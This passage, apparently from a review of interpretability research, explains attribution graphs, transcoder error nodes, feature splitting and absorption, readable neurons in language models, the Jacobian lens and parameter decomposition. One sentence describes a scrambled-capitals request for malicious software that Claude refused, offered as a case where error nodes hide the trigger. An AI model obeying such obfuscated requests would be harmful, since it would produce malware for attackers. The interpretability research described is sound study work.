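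*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The interventions in step 5 are a weaker test than they may seem. The researchers keep attention fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph. The real test is whether the effects further along, including the effect on the answer, also match. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, because setting them to zero changed the output too little.

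### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

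The attribution graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because its features make the names of capitals more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group and also raise the score of "Austin" directly. Other connections run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

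Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

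For the swap experiment, the researchers made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activation.

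The swap is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. It does not measure how much that step contributed to the original answer compared with the direct link. The labels are also simplified. For example, one of the Texas features responds mainly to law and government in Texas. A separate late feature lowers the score of "Austin" just when it is the likely answer, perhaps to limit the model's confidence.

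Other researchers have found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ADAG* (2026), which uses questions about capitals to test a fully automatic method of grouping and describing the nodes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that several groups have built their own attribution graphs for open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also read images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators. In the *DifFRACT* experiments, features chosen from the graph corrected a model's colour bias more often than features that were merely active at the same time, but in one generator the edit still destroyed a third of the objects.

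### From one prompt to many

The Dallas graph describes one prompt, so it doesn't show which connections the model uses in general. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check this by running every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several routes at once to compute 36 + 59. One set of features detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Other features estimate the sum's size. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, which would have had the last digit of 6 + 6.

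Arithmetic explains why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature's input *h* is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4).

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. A network therefore cannot compute a feature for "the sum is 5" from the two numbers in a single step without the feature also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The features for pairs of digits provide the intermediate step.

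Most of the fixed connection weights between features active on addition problems made sense, but across all features, interference made the weights much harder to interpret. Even in arithmetic, the researchers mislabelled features when they looked only at ordinary text. For example, they labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts are probably less reliable.

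### What the graphs leave in error terms

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. They say that even in these cases, the circuits they describe cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is reconstruction loss. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained on a standard measure of squared error, with an average of 235 active features per token. Step 1 puts the missing part into error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own. In graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative of the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from prompt to answer passes through at least one error node. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure is 63%.

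Sometimes the error nodes hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. In one case, the researchers sent Claude a request in scrambled capitals and misspelled words for malicious software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The reply is that error nodes at least make the gap visible, and that larger dictionaries reduce it. The gains shrink, though. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With *N* entries in the dictionary, the unexplained share of the variation is about

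0.186 + 2.708 × *N*^(−0.317).

Enlarging the dictionary from 16,000 entries to a million lowers the unexplained variation from about 31% to 22%, but by this formula no dictionary, however large, would get below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation and may not apply to other methods. The unexplained variation also doesn't measure how much behaviour is missing. In another study, Marks and colleagues explained most of a small model's subject–verb agreement with about 100 features, but removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

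The features that are present can also be misleading, because a transcoder may produce the right output in a different way from the original layer. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the corrected replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test.

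Graphs also show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. To explain why Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the researchers compared his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin", to find which features Jordan's name had switched off.

### Unexplained attention

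Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for the answer "Sally" shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. It omits the real explanation, which is that a head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Researchers already knew how to find this mechanism from the heads' weights, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a step backwards in this respect.

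An attribution graph can omit the central step of a computation. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly picks option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it does not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. The researchers manually found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how attention used them.

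The gap can be reduced because the attention score has a simple form. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, with activations *f*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ, then, leaving errors and constants aside, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

*a*ᵀ(QᵀK)*s* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ *g*ⱼ *d*ᵢᵀ(QᵀK)*d*ⱼ.

If 200 features are active at each position, one attention head has 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) used interactions between such pairs to explain attention patterns and added them to attribution graphs. This answers the objection that the method has to ignore attention, but it makes the graph larger.

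### Feature splitting and absorption

Another objection is that the dictionary, rather than the model, may determine what counts as a feature. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, although several were active on some. Larger dictionaries made the features narrower still.

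The narrower features might be real distinctions that the model makes, but splitting can also happen when the data contain no finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues used data from two broad clusters, so there were only two true features. For most settings of the sparsity penalty, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two entries.

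In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose that direction *w*₁ stands for "starts with S" and direction *w*₂ for the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. For "short", the activation vector is *w*₁ + *w*₂. For other words starting with S, it is *w*₁. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

| Dictionary | Entry 1: encoder, direction | Entry 2: encoder, direction | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
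|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | *w*₁, *w*₁ | *w*₂, *w*₂ | Both | 2λ |
| Absorbing | *w*₁ − *w*₂, *w*₁ | *w*₂, *w*₁ + *w*₂ | Entry 2 only | 1.41λ |

Training pushes toward the absorbing dictionary because it has the lower penalty. Its first entry is active on every S word except "short", so it still looks like a clean "starts with S" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. The S feature did not activate on "short", and a feature for the word carried the information about its first letter. Switching off that feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 in logit difference, while switching off any other feature changed it by no more than 0.5. Absorption is therefore a practical problem for anyone using a feature as a detector.

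Researchers address this in two main ways. In attribution graphs, they group the fragments into supernodes, which worked well in the Dallas example but takes judgement and time. They also use "Matryoshka" autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls. These require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so general features cannot leave gaps for specific ones to fill. On first letters in Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the rate of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but reduced explained variation by two percentage points. However, researchers impose the hierarchy, and the design was no better than others on board-game models whose true features are known.

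Results from 2026 also suggest that the more important features are fairly stable. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries from different random starts and found that the features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The features that did not reappear had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns.

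### Readable features in random networks

If features reflect what a network has learned, they should disappear when its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They scored the features with the usual method, in which a language model describes each feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to pick out other places where the feature is active.

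In many settings, features from random and trained networks had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control experiment where the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still carries information about which token it is reading, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for a particular word even though training did not create that feature.

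Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained networks were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks, later-layer features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The usual scores do not reflect this difference.

In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on a normal language model. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well on one test of editing facts.

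More demanding tests do separate trained networks from random ones. In a study of chess models, features from a trained network reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, while features from a random network scored 0.01. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information about the board. On the Mary and John task, dictionaries with frozen random directions were also much worse at changing the answer with a few edits. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a feature. The Texas swap is better evidence because it changed the answer predictably.

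### Quantities that lie on a curve

A dictionary represents each feature as a direction and the feature's strength as the distance along it, but some quantities do not fit this form. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) examines how a language model counts characters to decide where to break lines of text. Shi and colleagues report that the model represents the count along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and that a sparse dictionary splits this curve into many separate features.

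Suppose, for example, that a model stores a count as an angle θ, at the point (cos θ, sin θ). Two numbers describe every point exactly, but a single direction is not enough, because the position along any direction rises and then falls as the angle increases. An autoencoder that can use only one dictionary entry at a time has to spread its entries around the circle. With eight evenly spaced entries, the average squared error is about 5% of the vector's squared length. With 32, it is about 0.3%. The reconstruction is very good, but the dictionary contains 32 features, each for a narrow range of counts, and nothing in it indicates that they belong to one quantity.

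An attribution graph made from these features could correctly show how the model goes from one count to the next without showing the simpler explanation, that the model moves a point along a curve. The same problem could arise for days of the week, months and years, which Engels and colleagues found are represented as circles. In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder on curved representations in Llama 3.1 8B, and all five needed far more features than there are dimensions in the space containing the curve.

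These findings do not rule out explanations in terms of parts. The circles for days and months each lie in a plane, which two directions can describe, so the relevant part is the plane. A circle can also result from superposition, when a layer squeezes related features into too few dimensions, as with the pentagon. Researchers have to determine whether a circle arose this way before they decide whether to group its features or keep them separate.

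In July 2025, Anthropic researchers described a method that replaces MLP layers with small linear transformations, each active on only some inputs. In their addition example, a transcoder had learned a separate lookup feature for each sum, and they proposed that a few transformations could replace those features. They called the method preliminary.

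## Whether single neurons can be read after all

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to explain a network through a second network, which makes its own errors. Neurons are already part of the original network and anyone can list them, so reading them doesn't require a second one. Even so, many researchers had stopped trying to read individual neurons by 2023. In 2026 several groups tried again and found most neurons much easier to understand than earlier work had suggested.

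### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Two examples from InceptionV1 were especially influential. One was a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and the other was a car feature that seemed to be spread, in the next layer, over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues interpreted this spreading as superposition. They thought the network stored the car feature in neurons with spare capacity, and that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity.

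Language models looked even less promising. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they rated the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

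Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind about InceptionV1. He reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing the car feature there for later use. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense in the original, but he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the new version.

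Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger version had a separate neuron for each kind. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have contained the strangest mixtures. The result is good evidence against superposition in one image classifier, although it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret. A language model has far more rare facts to store, so it might behave differently.

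### Gated neurons and their two signs

The neurons of InceptionV1 compute one weighted sum each. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two sums and multiply them. For a residual stream vector *x*, a gated neuron computes

*p* = *g* · *x*  *q* = *u* · *x*

*a* = SiLU(*p*) × *q*

and adds *a* × *w* to the stream. Training fixes the vectors *g*, *u* and *w*. The function SiLU(*p*) = *p* / (1 + e^(−*p*)) is close to *p* when *p* is well above zero, and close to zero when *p* is well below it. The first sum therefore acts as a gate, and the second determines the sign of the activation:

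| Gate sum *p* | Second sum *q* | Activation *a* | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | A large multiple of *w* |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | A large multiple of −*w* |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Almost nothing |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | Almost nothing |

A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. The two signs can occur on different texts and promote different words, so researchers describe them separately. Cammarata calls them the neuron's two "poles".

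Ignoring the sign can hide what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. In practice, it therefore adds −*w*, which makes the model more likely to output "John". It does this for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

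### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Even if neurons are readable, an explanation that needs too many of them is of little use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the size of circuits made of neurons with that of circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, using Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

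They scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then tested this circuit on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness has the same form as in the MIB benchmark, with 1 as a perfect score. For completeness, they ablated the circuit *C* and left the rest of the network *N* running:

completeness = (*m*(*N* \ *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

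A perfect score here is 0, meaning the model does no better without the circuit than with everything ablated. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features, and they had no error terms.

Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because researchers usually represented an MLP layer by the vector it adds to the residual stream, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

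They also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. When it calculates gradients, RelP treats the attention shares, the scaling factors and the non-linear part of SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two numbers. Without this halving, multiplying each number by its gradient would count the product twice, since *p* × *q* + *q* × *p* = 2*pq*. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

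A small circuit does not prove that each of its neurons has only one function. A neuron that helps with subject–verb agreement could do many other things on other texts, and the test sentences came from only four templates. The researchers' version of the Dallas experiment provides better evidence about what neurons represent. They found small groups of neurons that represent the step from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

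### One main job, with offshoots

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly nine in ten poles do mainly one thing, although many of them also have minor offshoots close to that main job. About 7% combine two jobs that are related to each other, and he cannot yet explain some 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

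He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that has learned to respond to one thing starts responding to something closely related, and may later extend again. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things.

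Under superposition, a network would put features together only because they rarely interfere. Many other groupings would work almost as well, so researchers could learn almost nothing from the one it happens to use. If neurons instead grow by recursive generalization, each new use is related to an earlier one, and copies of the network saved during training should show the uses appearing in that order. Cammarata says this holds everywhere he has looked.

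Connections found after training can mislead, because almost any two uses of a neuron can be linked through enough intermediate steps. The order in which the uses appeared is therefore better evidence than a plausible story about the trained neuron. Even when that order is clear, the neuron still responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", so an accurate label has to mention both.

### Testing written descriptions

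Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses a few experts in each layer for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

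That increase is modest but not negligible. If a model's loss was 2, a 2.9% rise would typically lower the probability it gives to the correct next token by about 6%. The 2.9% is also an average, so the increase can be larger on particular kinds of text.

Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode.

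AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, another language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading when the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

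In the harder simulation test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron. The result covers only strong activations, which account for most of a neuron's influence.

The agents' descriptions also had to be good enough to use for writing new text that activates the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description has identified something that drives the neuron, but other, unrelated inputs may drive it too.

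### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap instead studied what neurons contribute to the output. They translated each neuron's output vector into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

An older method, the logit lens, takes a vector from the middle of a network and multiplies it by the matrix *W*ᵤ, which normally converts the final stream vector into a score for each token. This assumes that the middle layers represent things in the same way as the last one. The J-lens first translates the vector with a matrix *J*, which the researchers calculate separately for each layer:

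*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Jh*))

The derivative measures how a small change to the stream at position *t* affects the final layer at the same or a later position *t*′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

Averaging over prompts separates what a vector usually does from what it does in one context. Suppose that pushing the stream in some direction raises the score of "John" by 0.5 in every prompt, but raises the score of "the" by 2 in half the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. A reading from one prompt would mostly show the effect on "the", but in the average that effect cancels out and only the effect on "John" remains.

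When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers. Neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer, so the lens can reveal more than the next word.

Shone and Dunlap's main result from applying the lens to neurons was that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on superposition because each neuron has a single output vector *w*. If one neuron served two unrelated features, as in the toy models, it would push the stream towards both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part.

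Shone and Dunlap also answer two other common objections to reading single neurons. The first is that representations change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they find that these neurons generally stand for related concepts. This looks more like the compositional code in the earlier example with coloured shapes, which had separate neurons for red and for circles, than like a dense code.

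The J-lens has limits that could make neurons look simpler than they are. It names only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The paper that introduced it also found that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the stream that the lens describes. A neuron that wrote one concept the lens can name and another it cannot would seem to have a single meaning.

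Part of the noise comes from the averaging. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions give very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each one, and learns to discard clusters that give poor readings.

### What counts as one job

The three studies of what neurons mean all find them cleaner than expected, but they count different things:

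| Study | What it counts | When a neuron counts as clean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Each sign of a neuron's activation | It has one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Each neuron's modes | One mode has nearly all the effect | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of what a neuron adds | It does not add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more |

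Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles raises the share of cases with one main role. A neuron with one role when its activation is positive and an unrelated role when it is negative counts as two such cases, although many people would call the whole neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main role at each pole.

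The "John" neuron responds to both computer security and the Bible, so a description of its inputs would need to include both. Its output promotes a single word, but one word can express several concepts. A neuron that promotes "court" for both tennis and law would appear to represent one concept if we looked only at the tokens it promotes.

The cut-off for weak activations matters too. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Activations that seemed unrelated often came just before the word "boat", which the researchers' tool had missed because it covered only earlier text. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

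He thinks the exact number of things that share a neuron matters less than why they share it. That is reasonable for testing the theory of superposition, but anyone who wants to use a neuron as a detector needs to know everything that activates it, including the rare cases. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do.

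### Larger models and harder texts

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold from the smallest Gemma to the largest, so the number needed still rose:

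| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten words per neuron, an account of how the largest Gemma model processes one token would run to nearly three million words. Readable neurons alone will therefore not give the compact description that Lillicrap and Kording ask for, though single neurons may still be readable, and their number grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

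The group also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on whether one counts the shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. If its neurons are counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

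Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because of the router. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in numbers, whatever else they might respond to. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, because that model has no router.

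The choice of texts could matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that people want to understand networks largely to anticipate surprising behaviour. Neurons that look clean on ordinary text may not stay clean on the texts that produce surprises. The post suggests testing with nonsense, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

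Shone and Dunlap cite a precedent for this worry, a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The tests of Tigges and colleagues' descriptions would be more convincing if they included such texts, especially since a rare mode may not appear in an ordinary sample.

### From readable neurons to a readable computation

Researchers can know what each neuron represents without knowing how the network reaches an answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find a network's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and places the J-lens in the first group. To recover the algorithm, researchers also have to understand the connections. Neuron *i* affects a later neuron *j* directly through two numbers, *g*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ for the gate and *u*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ for the other sum.

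A circuit of 200 neurons has fewer than 20,000 pairs to check. The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and these form about 40 billion pairs. Many of the connections between them may be interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that many of the weights between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features they connected were never active together.

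The combined effect of several neurons may also differ from what their separate descriptions suggest. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector worked well for its own task, but their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. These experiments show that a model can respond to a sum in ways that nobody could predict from its terms, but they don't show how often neurons behave like this, because Hewitt trained the vectors to do so.

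Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that a typical well-trained transformer has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, a view that would fit both readable neurons and cluttered connections. The stream needs compression much more, since it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons and carries information between all the layers. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

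Her argument concerns networks close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity does not need superposition anywhere. The argument is mostly theoretical, but she also cites an experiment in which researchers at Goodfire split a language model's weights into separate components and found that the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons. If each neuron served many unrelated mechanisms, one would expect more components than neurons.

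## Splitting the weights into working components

In the Goodfire experiment that Linsefors cites and also worked on, researchers looked for a network's parts in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe the experiment in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026. They begin by objecting that transcoders and other methods based on activations use functions of a different form from the network's own. Researchers can learn from a transcoder which features interact, but not which weights to edit to change one behaviour. Because a transcoder is much wider than the MLP layer it replaces, it can also carry out computations that the layer could not.

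In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network, though accurate, is needlessly long and relies on polysemantic parts. They proposed writing all of the network's weights as one long vector and splitting it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. A single component could contain all those weights, with zeros everywhere else. Removing it should change the output when the network uses the fact and make no difference otherwise.

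### Four requirements

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Any set of components that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the whole network.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network could count as one component. The demand about sets of components rules out a lookup table. Such a table would have a separate component for every training text, with weights that reproduce the network's output on that text, plus one more component so that they all add up to the network's weights. Only one component would be needed for each text, but the collection would contain no information about how the network works. The table fails when the other components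 stay switched on, because they interfere with the one needed for that text.

The same demand changes what counts as needed. Suppose that on some input, component A raises a score by 3 and component B lowers it by 3, while the rest of the network contributes 5:

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | ½ | 6.5 |

Removing A and B together leaves the score at 5, so both would seem unnecessary under a test that only removes them jointly. Removing just one changes the score, so both count as needed under the stricter test. If a decomposition passes the stricter test, explanations of single inputs can also be combined, because keeping the components needed for one input does no harm on another.

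### How the training works

Storing whole components would take too much memory. The method therefore splits each weight matrix *W* into rank-one pieces, which the paper calls subcomponents, and leaves the grouping for later:

*W* ≈ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

For an input vector *x*, piece *i* computes *v*ᵢ · *x* and adds that multiple of *u*ᵢ to the matrix's output, so it reads along one direction and writes along another. Each piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that share dimensions in superposition.

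In the exclusive-or network, the four weights from the inputs to the neurons are all 1, so they form a single piece. It sends both neurons the number of inputs that are on. The network also shows why the method has to test partial removal. When both inputs are on, the correct output is 0. If we remove the piece completely, neither neuron is active and the output is still 0, so the piece seems unnecessary for this input. But if we keep half of it, neuron A has an activation of 1, neuron B has 0, and the output changes to 1, which shows that the network does need the piece.

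To find out which pieces an input needs, the researchers train a second network alongside the pieces. For every piece at every token, it predicts a causal importance *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that any share of it can go. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask

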